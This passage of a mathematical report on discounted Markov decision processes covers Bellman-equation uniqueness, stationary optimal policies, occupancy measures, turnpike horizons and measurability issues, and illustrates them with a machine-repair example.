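The inverse exists because of the contraction. If (I − βP_μ)J = 0, then J = βP_μJ, so ‖J‖ ≤ β‖J‖ and J = 0, and a square matrix that sends only the zero vector to zero has an inverse. Grand-Clément obtains the same formula by adding up the costs period by period:

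(I − βP_μ)⁻¹ = I + βP_μ + β²P_μ² + ….

The entries of P_μᵗ are the probabilities of being in each state t periods later, so each entry of the inverse is the expected discounted number of visits to one state when starting from another. For example, if the machine's owner always repairs, the entry for visits to the worn state is 1.525 starting from good and 2.373 starting from worn. Each visit costs 8, which gives the costs of 12.20 and 18.98.

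### Solving the machine exactly

Write g for the value of J in the good state and w for its value in the worn state. The owner has no decision to make when the machine is good, so under any stationary policy, and in the Bellman equation too,

g = 0.9 (0.8g + 0.2w), which gives g = 9w/14.

If the owner always repairs, w = 8 + 0.9g = 8 + 81w/140, so w = 1120/59, or about 18.98, and g = 720/59, or about 12.20. If the owner never repairs, w = 2 + 0.9w, so w = 20 and g = 90/7, or about 12.86.

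Both pairs are fixed points, but of different operators T_μ. The Bellman equation requires w to equal the smaller of the two right-hand sides, with the same g = 9w/14:

w = min{ 2 + 0.9w, 8 + 81w/140 }.

The value w = 1120/59 satisfies this equation, but w = 20 does not, because repairing would then cost only about 19.57.

In this small case one can also see directly that there is no third solution. Moving everything to one side turns the equation into

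max{ 0.1w − 2, 59w/140 − 8 } = 0.

Both expressions inside the braces increase with w, so their maximum also increases and is zero for at most one value of w. Every function on two states is bounded, so (720/59, 1120/59) is the only solution.

### Where the proof uses each assumption

In Banach's proof, β < 1 makes the sum of the steps finite in the first part and rules out a second solution in the last part. Without it, there may be no solution or more than one. If β = 1, the equation for the good machine gives g = w, and the equation for the worn machine becomes w = min{2 + w, 8 + w} = w + 2, which has no solution. If all costs were zero and β = 1, every constant function would be a solution.

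Because costs are bounded, the Bellman operator T maps bounded functions to bounded functions. Completeness is needed only to show that a solution exists, since without it the iterates could approach a limit outside the set. For example, multiplication by 0.9 is a contraction on the positive numbers, but it has no fixed point there because its iterates approach zero.

The functions must also be bounded, because the distance between two solutions may otherwise be infinite, and the inequality ‖J − J'‖ ≤ β‖J − J'‖ then does not force them to be equal. Uniqueness is therefore guaranteed only among bounded functions. For example, a process with states 0, 1, 2, … and β = 0.9 moves from n to n+1 in every period at no cost. The Bellman equation is J(n) = 0.9 J(n+1). The true cost is J = 0, but J(n) = k/0.9ⁿ solves the equation for every number k. With k = 1, the settlement price is 1 in state 0,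 1.11 in state 1 and 2.87 in state 10. Each price is justified only by the higher price in the next state, although nobody ever has to pay anything. Such unbounded solutions are easy to discard when costs are bounded, because the cost of every policy is also bounded. With unbounded costs, the true cost function may itself be unbounded, so one needs another way to identify it.

### Shapley, Blackwell and Denardo

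Shapley used the contraction argument for games in 1953. His operator replaces the minimum over actions with the value of a matrix game, which is the amount each player can guarantee on average when both choose at the same time and may randomise. *Shapley's Stochastic Games* explains why this operator is a contraction. If no entry of the payoff matrix changes by more than x, the value of the game changes by at most x, as with a minimum. Play continues with a probability of at most one minus the smallest stopping probability, so the operator multiplies distances by at most that number, and the rest of the proof is the same as above.

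The stopping probability in these games may depend on the state and the actions, so adding a constant k to J need not raise TJ by the same amount in every state. Blackwell's argument still works because it needs only T(J + k) ≤ TJ + βk for k ≥ 0, and here β can be the largest probability that play continues.

The argument hardly depends on costs or probabilities, and in 1967 Eric Denardo published a general theory based on the properties that the various models share. His theory starts with a function h(s,a,J), the cost of taking action a in state s when J gives the cost from the next state onward. For an MDP, h(s,a,J) = c(s,a) + β Σ P(s'|s,a) J(s'), but h could also be the worst case over several possible sets of transition probabilities. Denardo found that contraction alone guarantees a unique solution, and that this solution is optimal if monotonicity also holds.

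Contraction guarantees that the equation has exactly one solution, but not that this solution is the lowest achievable cost. Suppose that there is one state and two actions. If J is the future cost, the first action gives a total cost of 1 − J/2, and the second always gives 2. Then TJ = min{1 − J/2, 2} is a contraction with factor 1/2, and its only fixed point is 2/3. But a controller who takes the first action now and the second afterwards has a total cost of 1 − 2/2 = 0, which is lower. Monotonicity rules this out in an MDP, because a higher future cost can never lower the total cost.

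Denardo also allowed for operators that shrink distances only after N applications. This covers processes that cannot stop in some periods but have at least some minimum chance of stopping within any N periods. If Tᴺ is a contraction, it has a unique fixed point F. Since Tᴺ(TF) = T(TᴺF) = TF, the function TF is also a fixed point of Tᴺ, so TF = F. Every fixed point of T is also a fixed point of Tᴺ, so F is the only fixed point of T.

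Bertsekas (2022), in *Abstract Dynamic Programming*, organises the subject around monotonicity and contraction, and calls the rest of a problem's structure "largely inconsequential". The book also extends Denardo's theory to a weighted sup norm, which divides |J(s)| by a positive weight that may vary with the state, so J can grow without limit where the weight does. In the *Introduction* to an earlier edition, Bertsekas notes that nearly all dynamic programming models are monotone but only some are contractions. In most of the others, the optimal cost still solves the Bellman equation but may not be the only solution. A textbook from QuantEcon, an open-source economics project, therefore builds its general theory on monotonicity and related order properties instead of contraction.

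## Why can the best policy be the same in every period?

An owner who finds the machine worn at date 50 faces the same problem as one who finds it worn at date 0. Discounting to date 0 instead of date 50 multiplies every remaining cost by 0.9^50, or about 0.005, which doesn't change which plan is cheapest. So the best plan for a worn machine at date 0 is still best at date 50.

### The remaining problem is the original one

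The same holds for any MDP. After a history h_t that ends in state s_t, a policy π prescribes an action for every way the history might continue. These prescriptions form a policy π' for a process that starts in s_t, and the expected remaining cost, discounted to date 0, is β^t J_π'(s_t). Any policy can serve as π', whatever the date and history, so the lowest expected remaining cost is β^t J*(s_t). This cost depends on the history only through s_t and on the date only through the factor β^t.

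In a 1964 paper on memoryless strategies (abstract reprinted in Celebratio Mathematica), Blackwell considered a single decision. Someone observes x and y, then picks an action a, and their income depends only on y and a. Blackwell showed that if x and y come from a known distribution, the person gains nothing by letting a depend on x. In an MDP, x is the past and y is the current state.

This reasoning shows that an action which is a good start at date 0 is also a good start at date 50, but it does not prove that a policy made up entirely of good starts is good. Suppose that a controller can either collect a payment of 1, which ends the process, or wait at no cost. Without discounting, waiting is a good start at every date, because the payment will still be available at the next one. But a controller who always waits never collects it. With β = 0.9, waiting one period reduces the payment's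 present value by a tenth, so waiting is no longer a good start. The proof has to use β < 1 to exclude such cases.

### A greedy policy attains the fixed point

Let F be the Bellman operator's only fixed point, which exists because T is a contraction. With finitely many actions, some action attains the minimum in (TF)(s) for every state s. Let μ be a stationary policy that always takes such an action, so μ is greedy for F. Then

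T_μ F = TF = F.

So F is a fixed point of T_μ. The only fixed point of T_μ is J_μ, the cost of following μ forever, so J_μ = F.

### No policy does better

It remains to show that no policy costs less than F, even if it randomises or uses the whole past. For each state and action, define

Δ(s,a) = c(s,a) + β Σ P(s'|s,a) F(s') − F(s).

This is the extra cost of taking action a once and following μ afterwards, compared with following μ from the start. It is never negative, because F(s) is the minimum of the first two terms over all actions, and it is zero exactly when a attains that minimum.

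Now take any policy π and any starting state s. Given the history up to date t and the action a_t, the expected value of c(s_t,a_t) + βF(s_{t+1}) is F(s_t) + Δ(s_t,a_t). The rest of the history drops out, because the next state depends only on s_t and a_t. Multiplying by β^t, taking expectations and adding up dates 0 to n−1 cancels all the intermediate values of F and leaves

E[ Σ β^t c(s_t,a_t) + β^n F(s_n) ] = F(s) + E[ Σ β^t Δ(s_t,a_t) ], with both sums over t < n.

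The left-hand side is the cost of following π for n periods, with F as the terminal cost. Since Δ is never negative, this cost is at least F(s).

The last step is to let n grow. The left-hand side differs from J_π(s) in two ways: it omits the costs from date n onwards, and it includes the settlement. Each is at most β^n C/(1−β) in absolute value, the second because F = J_μ. Both go to zero, so

J_π(s) = F(s) + E[ Σ β^t Δ(s_t,a_t) ] ≥ F(s), summed over all dates.

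Since μ has cost F and no policy has a lower cost, F = J* and μ is optimal. For the machine, setting n = 100 already shows that no policy can beat the cost of always repairing by more than about 0.004.

The equation also gives the cost of each mistake. For a worn machine, Δ is zero for repairing and 6/59, or about 0.10, for running. An owner who always runs it makes this mistake in every period, which adds (6/59)/(1−0.9), or about 1.02, and raises the total cost from the minimum of 18.98 to 20. If the owner instead runs it for one period each time it wears out and then repairs it, the expected discounted number of mistakes is 2.09, and the owner pays 0.21 more than necessary.

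Light reaches the same bound by looking only one period ahead. Suppose no policy costs less than y(s) from any state s. After its first action, any policy π continues with some policy, which also costs at least y. So J_π ≥ Ty, which makes Ty another lower bound for every policy. Repeating the step gives the lower bounds T²y, T³y and so on, which converge to F. For the machine, one can start from y = 0, because no policy costs less than 0. The lower bound for a worn machine is then 2 after one step and 3.8 after two, and it keeps rising towards 18.98.

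### One rule for every starting state, without dice

The policy μ is optimal from every starting state because its choice in one state doesn't restrict its choice in another. In each state, the greedy action minimises the current cost plus the discounted average of the same function F. Randomising cannot lower the total cost, because a random action's expected extra cost is the average of the Δ's, which cannot be below the smallest Δ. A randomised policy is therefore optimal from every starting state only if it randomises among optimal actions.

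If two policies are optimal from only one starting state, choosing at random between their actions in each state may not be optimal. In an example by Grand-Clément, the process moves from the start through one of two intermediate states to a good or a bad final state. One policy takes action 1 everywhere and reaches the good state through the first intermediate state, while another takes action 2 everywhere and reaches it through the second. Both are optimal from the start, although each would take the wrong action in the intermediate state it never visits. A policy that tosses a coin between the two actions in every state therefore ends up in the bad state half the time. This cannot happen with two stationary policies that are optimal from every starting state, because each takes an optimal action in every state.

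A controller might also randomise only once, by using a lottery to choose a whole policy at date 0 and then following it throughout. Strauch and Veinott (1966), in *A property of sequential control processes*, showed that for any such lottery, some single policy gives the process the same probabilities, so the controller gains nothing from the lottery.

### Counting visits

Another proof ignores the order of events and counts how often each action occurs in each state. Let p(s) be the probability of starting in state s. The occupancy measure of a policy π is

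x_π(s,a) = Σ β^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a), summed over all dates,

the expected discounted number of times that the controller takes action a in state s. These numbers add up to 1/(1−β), which is 10 for the machine. The expected cost is

Σ c(s,a) x_π(s,a), summed over all states and actions.

It is linear in x_π, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected cost.

Every occupancy measure satisfies one equation per state. Visits to s' happen either at date 0 or one period after some other visit, so

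Σ_a x(s',a) = p(s') + β Σ P(s'|s,a) x(s,a), with the last sum over all s and a.

The flow constraints require the discounted visits to a state to equal the flow into it. They hold for history-dependent policies too, because the next state depends only on the current state and action.

Conversely, every nonnegative x that satisfies the flow constraints is the occupancy measure of a randomised stationary policy. Let x(s) be the sum of x(s,a) over actions. In each state s with x(s) > 0, let the policy σ take action a with probability

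σ(a|s) = x(s,a)/x(s),

and let it do anything in the other states. Substituting x(s,a) = x(s)σ(a|s) into the flow constraints gives

x(s') = p(s') + β Σ P_σ(s'|s) x(s), summed over s,

where P_σ contains the transition probabilities under σ. The visits under σ satisfy the same linear equations, and these have only one solution because I − βP_σ has an inverse. So σ visits each state x(s) times and takes each action there x(s,a) times.

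So for any policy, however complicated, some randomised stationary policy has the same occupancy measure and hence the same expected cost. The five policies from the beginning of the report compare as follows when the machine starts in the worn state.

| What the owner does with a worn machine | Discounted runs | Discounted repairs | Cost | Chance of repair in the matching stationary policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
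| Always repairs it | 0 | 2.37 | 18.98 | 1 |
| Repairs it at dates 0, 2, 4, …, otherwise runs it | 0.54 | 2.24 | 19.04 | 0.81 |
| Tosses a fair coin each period | 1.92 | 1.92 | 19.18 | 0.50 |
| Runs it for one period after it wears out, then repairs it | 2.09 | 1.88 | 19.20 | 0.47 |
| Always runs it | 10 | 0 | 20.00 | 0 |

The matching policy can depend on where the process starts, as RL Theory's online lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* point out. For an owner who repairs at even dates, the matching repair probability is 0.81 when starting from worn but 0.66 when starting from good. No single stationary policy matches both costs, because under every stationary policy the cost from good is 9/14 of the cost from worn. That ratio would make the cost from good 12.24 here, but the actual cost is 12.27.

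The stationary policy also matches only the expected numbers of visits, not whole paths. An owner who runs the machine for one period and then repairs it never runs a worn machine twice in a row, but the matching stationary policy often does. The two policies have the same expected cost but different distributions of total cost.

### Derman, Strauch and Borkar

Derman and Strauch (1966), in *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes*, matched the state-action probabilities of two policies at each date instead of their totals over all dates. For any starting state and policy π, they defined a Markov policy that takes action a in state s at date t with the probability that π would take it, given only that the process is in s at that date. At every date, the probability of being in state s and taking action a is then the same under both policies.

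The proof is by induction. At date 0 the two policies coincide. If they agree on the states and actions at date t, they agree on the states at date t+1, since the transition probabilities are the same. They then agree on the actions at date t+1 by the definition of the Markov policy. Derman and Strauch noted that an earlier theorem was similar, and they were mainly interested in long-run average frequencies. But because the policies match at each date separately, the result holds for any discount weights and for a finite horizon. Getting from a Markov policy to a stationary one requires the flow constraints, which rely on each date having β times the weight of the one before.

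The stationary match is older than some recent work suggests. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) credits the discounted result to Vivek Borkar, and *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) refers to a proof he published in 1988. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman present a proof of the match as their main contribution in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022). They have in mind reinforcement learning, where programs often combine several policies or change them as they run.

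### Why the corners are deterministic

The flow constraints and the conditions x(s,a) ≥ 0 define a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides and finitely many corners. For the machine, starting from worn, this region is a line segment. If r is the discounted number of repairs, the flow constraints fix the visits to the good state at 45r/14 and the runs at 10 − 59r/14. The cost is then

20 − 3r/7,

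with r anywhere from 0 to 140/59, or 2.37. Each of the uncountably many policies corresponds to a point on this segment, and its two ends are always running and always repairing. The cost falls steadily from one end to the other, so the best policy is at an end. In terms of the probability q of repairing under a stationary policy, the same cost is 20 − 60q/(14 + 45q), which is not linear. This is one reason to work with visits instead of probabilities.

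A corner is a feasible point that does not lie midway between two other feasible points. Suppose first that every state has a positive chance of being the starting state. With N states there are N flow constraints. If x has more than N positive entries, it can move slightly both forwards and backwards along some direction without violating any constraint, so it is not a corner. A corner therefore has at most N positive entries. Each state has at least one, since the process may start there, so each has exactly one. The corresponding policy is deterministic because it takes a single action in each state.

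Every deterministic stationary policy μ also gives a corner. If its occupancy measure were midway between two others, neither could give weight to an action that μ never takes. Both would then come from μ, so all three would be equal. *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery* (2023) uses essentially this argument in a more general model. *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes* (2012) gives every state one unit of starting mass and says that corners and deterministic policies then match one to one. If the process cannot start in some states, several policies may differ only in states they never visit, and these policies share a corner.

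A linear programme over a polytope always has a solution at one of the corners. So some deterministic stationary policy μ has the lowest average cost over the possible starting states, among all policies. This policy must also be optimal from each of those states. If another policy had a lower cost from some state s, using that policy when the process starts in s and μ otherwise would lower the average cost. The early paper *On Sequential Decisions and Markov Chains* had already used linear programmes to find optimal rules for several control problems.

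Linear programmes come in pairs, and the partner of this one has the unknown J(s) in place of visits. It maximises Σ p(s)J(s) subject to

J(s) ≤ c(s,a) + β Σ P(s'|s,a) J(s') for every state and action,

which is the same as J ≤ TJ. Applying T repeatedly to both sides gives J ≤ J*, so J* is the largest function that satisfies the constraints. If p(s) is zero in some states, there may be other solutions. Grand-Clément describes a case in which a greedy policy for one of these earns only half the best possible reward.

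### When the end date is known

On a finite horizon, the remaining problem gets shorter with each period that passes. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the usual method, which works backwards from the last period and generally gives a different decision rule for each date.

For the machine, let V_n be the minimum cost with n periods left, so V_0 = 0, and let d_n = V_n(worn) − V_n(good). With n periods left, repairing costs 6 more today than running and saves 0.9 d_{n−1} afterwards. So the owner should repair if d_{n−1} exceeds 6/0.9, or about 6.67.

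As long as running is best, V_n(worn) = 2 + 0.9 V_{n−1}(worn) and V_n(good) = 0.72 V_{n−1}(good) + 0.18 V_{n−1}(worn). Subtracting gives

d_n = 2 + 0.72 d_{n−1}, so d_n = 2(1 − 0.72^n)/0.28.

This gives d_8 = 6.63 and d_9 = 6.77, which is why the best action is to run with nine periods left but repair with ten. Once repairing is best, the recursion changes to d_n = 8 − 0.18 d_{n−1}. From then on d_n stays between 6.77 and 6.80, so repairing remains best for every longer horizon. The limit is 400/59, or about 6.78, which is the difference between the two values of J*.

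Feinberg and He (2025), in *Properties of Turnpike Functions for Discounted Finite MDPs*, define the turnpike integer as the smallest number of periods such that, for any horizon at least that long, every optimal first decision is also optimal on an infinite horizon. The machine's turnpike integer is 10, so an owner who makes a new ten-period plan each period and carries out only its first decision will always repair, as the best stationary policy does. *Turnpike Planning Horizons for a Markovian Decision Model* proved the general theorem and gave an upper bound on the horizon needed.

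The theorem holds because V_n converges to J* and there are only finitely many actions. Any action that is not optimal costs at least a fixed amount δ more than the best one. Once V_{n−1} is within δ/(2β) of J* in every state, the error is too small to make a wrong action look best. For the machine, δ is 6/59, and the contraction bound guarantees this accuracy only when at least 57 periods are left. The switch actually happens with far fewer periods left, because the decision depends only on the difference between two values, which converges faster than the values do.

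The horizon needed depends on β. In the machine example it is 7 periods for β = 0.95, 19 for β = 0.883 and 26 for β = 0.8824. The horizon grows without limit as β falls towards 15/17 (about 0.88235), because at that value running and repairing are equally good on an infinite horizon. Below 15/17, running is best on every horizon. *Uniform Turnpike Theorems for Finite Markov Decision Processes* shows that nearly all finite MDPs have discount factors near which this horizon, called the turnpike integer, grows without limit, although it is finite for each fixed β.

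Whether the best policy is the same in every period also depends on the final cost. If being left with a worn machine costs the owner 7 more than being left with a good one, repairing is best in every period, even the last. If it costs 7.5 more, the owner should repair with one period left, run with two left, and repair with three or more left. With two periods left, waiting one period to repair costs 9.2, while repairing at once costs 9.215 on average because the machine might wear out again before the end. So a first decision that is optimal on an infinite horizon may also be optimal on a short horizon, but not on a slightly longer one, before becoming optimal again on all longer horizons. If the final cost is J*, then V_n = J* for every n, and the best stationary policy is optimal on every finite horizon.

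Including the number of periods left in the state also makes any finite-horizon policy formally stationary, as Grand-Clément notes. The machine then has a separate "worn" state for each number of periods left, and the fixed rule is to repair in some of these states and run in others.

### What the proofs assumed

With finitely many states and actions, costs are bounded and some action attains each minimum. The proofs also relied on six other assumptions.

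- The horizon has no end, so the remaining problem never gets shorter.
- Costs, transition probabilities and available actions do not change with time. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) drops this assumption and obtains an optimal policy that picks an action for each combination of state and date.
- Each period's costs have β times the weight of the previous period's, with the same β < 1 throughout. Both the scaling argument and the flow constraints need this.
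- The controller observes the current state and knows the transition probabilities. Otherwise the past could help the controller work them out.
- The controller minimises the expected sum of costs. *Yet Another Distributional Bellman Equation* (2025) has an example with one state and two actions, which earn 0 and 1/2. If β = 1/2, the actions act as binary digits, and some sequence of them gives any total from 0 to 1. The two stationary policies give only 0 and 1, so neither suits a controller who wants a total of 1/3. For one common way of penalising risk, *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) proves that finite problems have an optimal policy that is stationary from some date on, but not necessarily from the start.
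- The controller can choose any available action in each state, without an overall limit on some other quantity. If the machine's owner could afford only one discounted repair on average, the segment of possible policies would end at r = 1, and the stationary policy at that end repairs a worn machine with probability 14/95, or about 0.15.

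## Does an optimal stationary policy still exist with infinitely many states or actions?

An optimal stationary policy does not always exist, but if costs are bounded and β < 1, then for any ε > 0 there is usually a stationary policy whose cost is within ε of optimal. Under these assumptions, an optimal stationary policy still exists when there are countably many states and each has finitely many actions, because the earlier proofs apply unchanged. With infinitely many actions, however, there may be none that minimizes the cost. If the states form a continuum, such as all stock levels between 0 and 1, the expectation in the Bellman operator may not exist.

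### When no action is cheapest

Suppose there is one state and action n costs 1/n, for n = 1, 2, 3, …. Taking action n forever costs 1/(n(1−β)), which approaches 0 as n grows. The optimal cost J* is therefore 0, but no policy attains it, because every policy has a positive expected cost in the first period, even if it randomises or uses the past.

A policy is ε-optimal if its cost is within ε of J* from every starting state. Here the policy that always takes action 1,000 is ε-optimal for ε = 0.01, and policies that always take a higher-numbered action achieve smaller ε. The problem has an ε-optimal stationary policy for every ε > 0 but no optimal policy.

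The same is true of any problem with bounded costs and states that we can list. As before, let F be the only bounded fixed point of T, and let Δ(s,a) be the extra cost, relative to F(s), of taking action a in state s and then paying F. The earlier identity J_π(s) = F(s) + E[ Σ β^t Δ(s_t,a_t) ] doesn't require any action to attain the minimum, so it still shows that no policy costs less than F. Now choose a rule μ that comes within ε(1−β) of the infimum in TF in every state, which means that Δ(s,μ(s)) ≤ ε(1−β). Then

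J_μ(s) ≤ F(s) + ε(1−β)(1 + β + β² + …) = F(s) + ε.

Such a rule exists for every ε > 0, because some action comes as close to an infimum as we like. So F = J*, and μ is ε-optimal. The factor 1−β is there because the controller may repeat a small mistake in every period. In the example, action 1,000 costs 0.001 more than the infimum each time, which adds up to 0.01 after discounting.

When no action minimizes the cost, using a more complicated policy doesn't help. In his 1970 paper "On stationary policies", Blackwell proved that if an optimal policy exists, then so does an optimal stationary one. For discounted costs and countably many states, the identity shows why. A policy that is optimal from every state can only start with actions for which Δ is zero, and a stationary policy that always takes such an action is also optimal.

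### Why expectations need measurable functions

When the states form a continuum, the sum over next states in TJ becomes an integral. Suppose the next state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each single point then has probability zero, so probabilities must be assigned to sets of points, such as the interval from 0.2 to 0.5, which has probability 0.3. Length can't be extended consistently to every subset of the line, so the usual theory assigns probabilities only to the Borel sets, which are built from intervals by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions.

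To average a function J over the next state, we need the probability that J(s') falls below each number r. These probabilities are defined if J is Borel measurable, meaning that for every r, the states where J lies below r form a Borel set. The controller's rule μ has to be measurable too, since otherwise the cost c(s,μ(s)) may have no average. So we need to choose a good action in each state in such a way that the resulting rule is measurable. Finding such a rule is the problem of measurable selection.

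### Blackwell's example

Minimising over actions can turn a Borel measurable function into one that is not. Bertsekas (2012) explains in *Measure Theoretic Issues in Dynamic Programming* that the minimum is below r in exactly those states where some action gives a total below r. These states are the projection onto the state axis of the set of all pairs (s,a) with a total below r. But even in the unit square, some Borel sets have projections that are not Borel. Projection preserves unions but not intersections, since two disjoint sets can have the same projection.

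Blackwell's 1965 paper used such a set. Light presents the example with rewards, restated here as costs. States and actions are numbers between 0 and 1, and B is a Borel set in the square whose projection E onto the state axis is not Borel. Taking action a in state s costs −1 if (s,a) is in B and 0 otherwise. If J = 0, then TJ is −1 on E and 0 elsewhere. So even though the costs are Borel measurable, T can map a Borel function to one that isn't Borel.

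Suppose that after one period the process moves to a state from which all costs are 0. Then J* is −1 on E and 0 elsewhere, because from any state in E the controller can choose an action that costs −1. Now suppose some Borel measurable policy came within 1/2 of J* from every state. Its cost would be at most −1/2 on E and at least 0 elsewhere, so E would be the set where its cost is negative. But the cost of a Borel measurable policy is a Borel function of the state, so E would be a Borel set, which it is not.

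Hence no Borel measurable policy, even one that uses the past, is ε-optimal for any ε below 1. Shreve and Bertsekas (1978), in *Alternative Theoretical Frameworks for Finite Horizon Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimal Control*, credit Blackwell with showing that Borel measurable ε-optimal policies need not exist. Unlike in the example with costs 1/n, every state here has an action that minimizes cost, but no Borel measurable rule comes close to the minimum in every state.

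### Light's theorem

Light's note, in its version of October 2026, identifies what the usual proof needs. Let D be a set of bounded measurable functions that is complete in the sup norm. It must also contain the zero function and, for each J in D, the constant function equal to the greatest lower bound of J. Light's theorem has two main conditions:

- If J is in D, then TJ is in D.
- For every J in D and every tolerance above zero, some measurable rule comes within that tolerance of the infimum in TJ in every state at once.

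Then J* is the only solution of the Bellman equation in D, and for every ε > 0 there is an ε-optimal stationary policy. Any measurable rule that attains the minimum in TJ* is optimal. The proof applies Banach's theorem inside D and then uses a rule within ε(1−β) of the infimum, as above.

These conditions are on the operator T, whereas most earlier theorems put conditions on the costs and transition probabilities. This approach keeps the dynamic programming almost as simple as in the finite case, but the conditions still need checking for each type of model, which can be hard. *Models with Restricted Policies*, a chapter in the first edition of Bertsekas's *Abstract Dynamic Programming*, has a similar theorem with two classes of functions, a larger one for the costs of individual policies and a smaller one for the optimal cost.

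### What Blackwell proved

If the costs and transition probabilities are Borel measurable and there are finitely or countably many actions, D can be the set of all bounded Borel functions. The infimum over actions is below r in exactly those states where some action gives a total below r. These states form a countable union of Borel sets, so the infimum is Borel measurable. We get a measurable rule by numbering the actions and choosing, in each state, the first one whose total is within a set tolerance of the infimum. This gives an ε-optimal stationary policy for every ε > 0, and an optimal one if there are finitely many actions, because the tolerance can then be zero.

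Blackwell proved these results in 1965 for finite and countable action sets. With uncountably many actions, his example shows that the same conclusion can fail, but he proved a weaker result, which Peerzada (2024) restates in *Positive Dynamic Programming*. For any probability distribution p over starting states and any ε > 0, some Borel measurable stationary policy is (p,ε)-optimal, meaning it is within ε of optimal from every starting state outside a set of probability zero under p. In the example, if p is uniform, a Borel rule can earn the −1 everywhere in E except on a set of length zero. For undiscounted rewards, Blackwell's 1967 paper guarantees near-optimality only on average over p.

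The exceptional set has probability zero, but it depends on p. Shreve and Bertsekas object that p is often unknown, or changes when the system runs repeatedly, and then the controller has to compute a new policy. The policy is also awkward to construct, because a rule for a later date has to work for almost every state the process may reach by then, and the distribution of those states depends on the earlier decisions.

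*On Stationary Strategies in Borel Dynamic Programming* proves that the supremum of the expected total reward is the same over randomised stationary policies as over deterministic ones. Randomising therefore does not lower the best achievable cost among stationary policies in these models.

### Compact actions and semicontinuous costs

Stronger assumptions about the model can avoid both problems, as in Maitra's (1968) *Discounted dynamic programming on compact metric spaces*. A set of actions is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to an action in the set. For sets of real numbers, this means the set is closed and bounded. A cost function is lower semicontinuous if its value can jump down at a limit but not up.

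In the example with costs 1/n, the actions have no limit in the set. Adding a limiting action, ∞, makes the set compact. If this action costs 0, it is optimal. If it costs 1, there is still no action with the lowest cost, because the cost jumps up at the limit.

In the general case, suppose that each state's available actions form a compact set, that limits of available actions are available, and that the bounded cost c(s,a) is lower semicontinuous. Suppose also that small changes in the state or action cause only small changes in the average of any bounded continuous function of the next state. Then D can be the set of bounded lower semicontinuous functions.

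For any state s and function J in D, there is a sequence of available actions whose totals c(s,a) + βE[J(s')] approach the infimum. By compactness, some subsequence converges to an available action. Because the total is lower semicontinuous, this action attains the infimum. The same argument, with a converging sequence of states and a minimizing action in each, shows that TJ is also lower semicontinuous. Lower semicontinuous functions are Borel measurable, and a selection theorem gives a Borel rule that picks a minimizing action in every state. Light's theorem then gives an exactly optimal stationary policy.

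Stronger assumptions also imply more about the solution. If the costs are continuous and the set of available actions changes continuously with the state, J* is continuous. Light also gives convexity conditions under which J* is convex and each state has only one best action.

A compact action set is not always necessary. *MDPs with Setwise Continuous Transition Probabilities* (2020) proves a selection theorem for inf-compact functions, for which the points with values below any given bound form a compact set. For example, a firm need not limit the size of its orders in advance if very large orders are very expensive. But the costs are then unbounded, so the contraction proof needs changes.

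### Universally measurable policies

The other repair keeps the model unchanged and allows more policies. It relies on analytic sets, which are the projections of Borel sets. The set E in Blackwell's example is analytic but not Borel. Every analytic set is universally measurable, which means that under any probability distribution it differs from some Borel set only by a set of probability zero. So E has a well-defined probability under every distribution.

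Now let D be the set of bounded lower semianalytic functions, meaning bounded functions J for which the set {s : J(s) < r} is analytic for every r. T preserves D because the projection of an analytic set is analytic. By the selection theorem in Bertsekas's 2012 account, for every ε > 0 there is a universally measurable rule that comes within ε of the infimum in every state and attains it wherever some action does. So there is an ε-optimal stationary policy for every ε > 0, and an optimal one if, in every state, some action attains the minimum in TJ*. In Blackwell's example, a universally measurable rule attains the −1 everywhere in E.

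Blackwell, Freedman and Orkin (1974), in *The Optimal Reward Operator in Dynamic Programming*, had already found ε-optimal policies for problems with finitely many moves. These policies are measurable with respect to the sets one can build from analytic sets by complements and countable unions. However, applying one such function after another can produce a function that is not measurable in this sense. This matters in control problems because today's action affects tomorrow's state, and tomorrow's rule is then applied to that state. Bertsekas and Shreve (1978), in *Stochastic Optimal Control*, developed a book-length theory using universally measurable functions, which do not have this problem, and followed it in 1979 with *Universally Measurable Policies in Dynamic Programming*.

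Allowing universally measurable policies as well as Borel measurable ones doesn't lower J*. Bertsekas and Shreve, in *Mathematical Issues in Dynamic Programming*, explain for finite horizons that, for any universally measurable policy and any one starting state, some Borel measurable policy has the same cost. The larger class matters only when a single policy has to do well from every starting state.

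Another approach avoids measurability requirements altogether by replacing expectations with outer integrals. The outer integral of a nonnegative function is the greatest lower bound of the expectations of measurable functions that lie above it, so it exists even if the function is not measurable. The basic results still hold, but two natural definitions of the outer integral can give different costs for the same policy.

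Bertsekas prefers universal measurability to semicontinuity because the assumptions of semicontinuous models "may be restrictive and/or hard to verify". But when those assumptions hold, they guarantee an exactly optimal Borel policy, which universal measurability alone does not.

### Inventory, savings and pricing

Light lists inventory management, saving and dynamic pricing as standard models with a continuum of states. Most versions of these models with bounded costs satisfy the compactness conditions.

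In an inventory model for fuel, the state is the current stock and the action is the amount to order. If the tank has a fixed capacity, the possible orders form a closed and bounded interval. A delivery might cost 50 plus 3 per litre, while ordering nothing costs 0. As the order shrinks to zero, its cost approaches 50, then drops to 0 at zero, so the cost is lower semicontinuous but not continuous. The next stock level depends continuously on the current stock and the order, with unmet demand lost. If average demand is finite and shortages cost a fixed amount per litre, expected costs are bounded and an optimal stationary policy exists.

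In a savings model, the state is a person's wealth and the action is how much to spend, between zero and all of it. If borrowing is impossible and the utility of spending is bounded and continuous, the compactness argument again shows that an optimal stationary policy exists. Logarithmic utility is unbounded, so it needs a different argument.

Pricing is less straightforward because demand may jump. If customers' probability of buying changes smoothly with the price, and prices are limited to a closed, bounded range, the compactness conditions hold. But suppose a customer buys one unit only if the price is strictly below a rival's price of 10. The seller's revenue approaches 10 as the price rises towards 10, then drops to 0 at 10, so there is no best price. If the customer also buys when the prices are equal, and the seller has unlimited stock, charging 10 is optimal.

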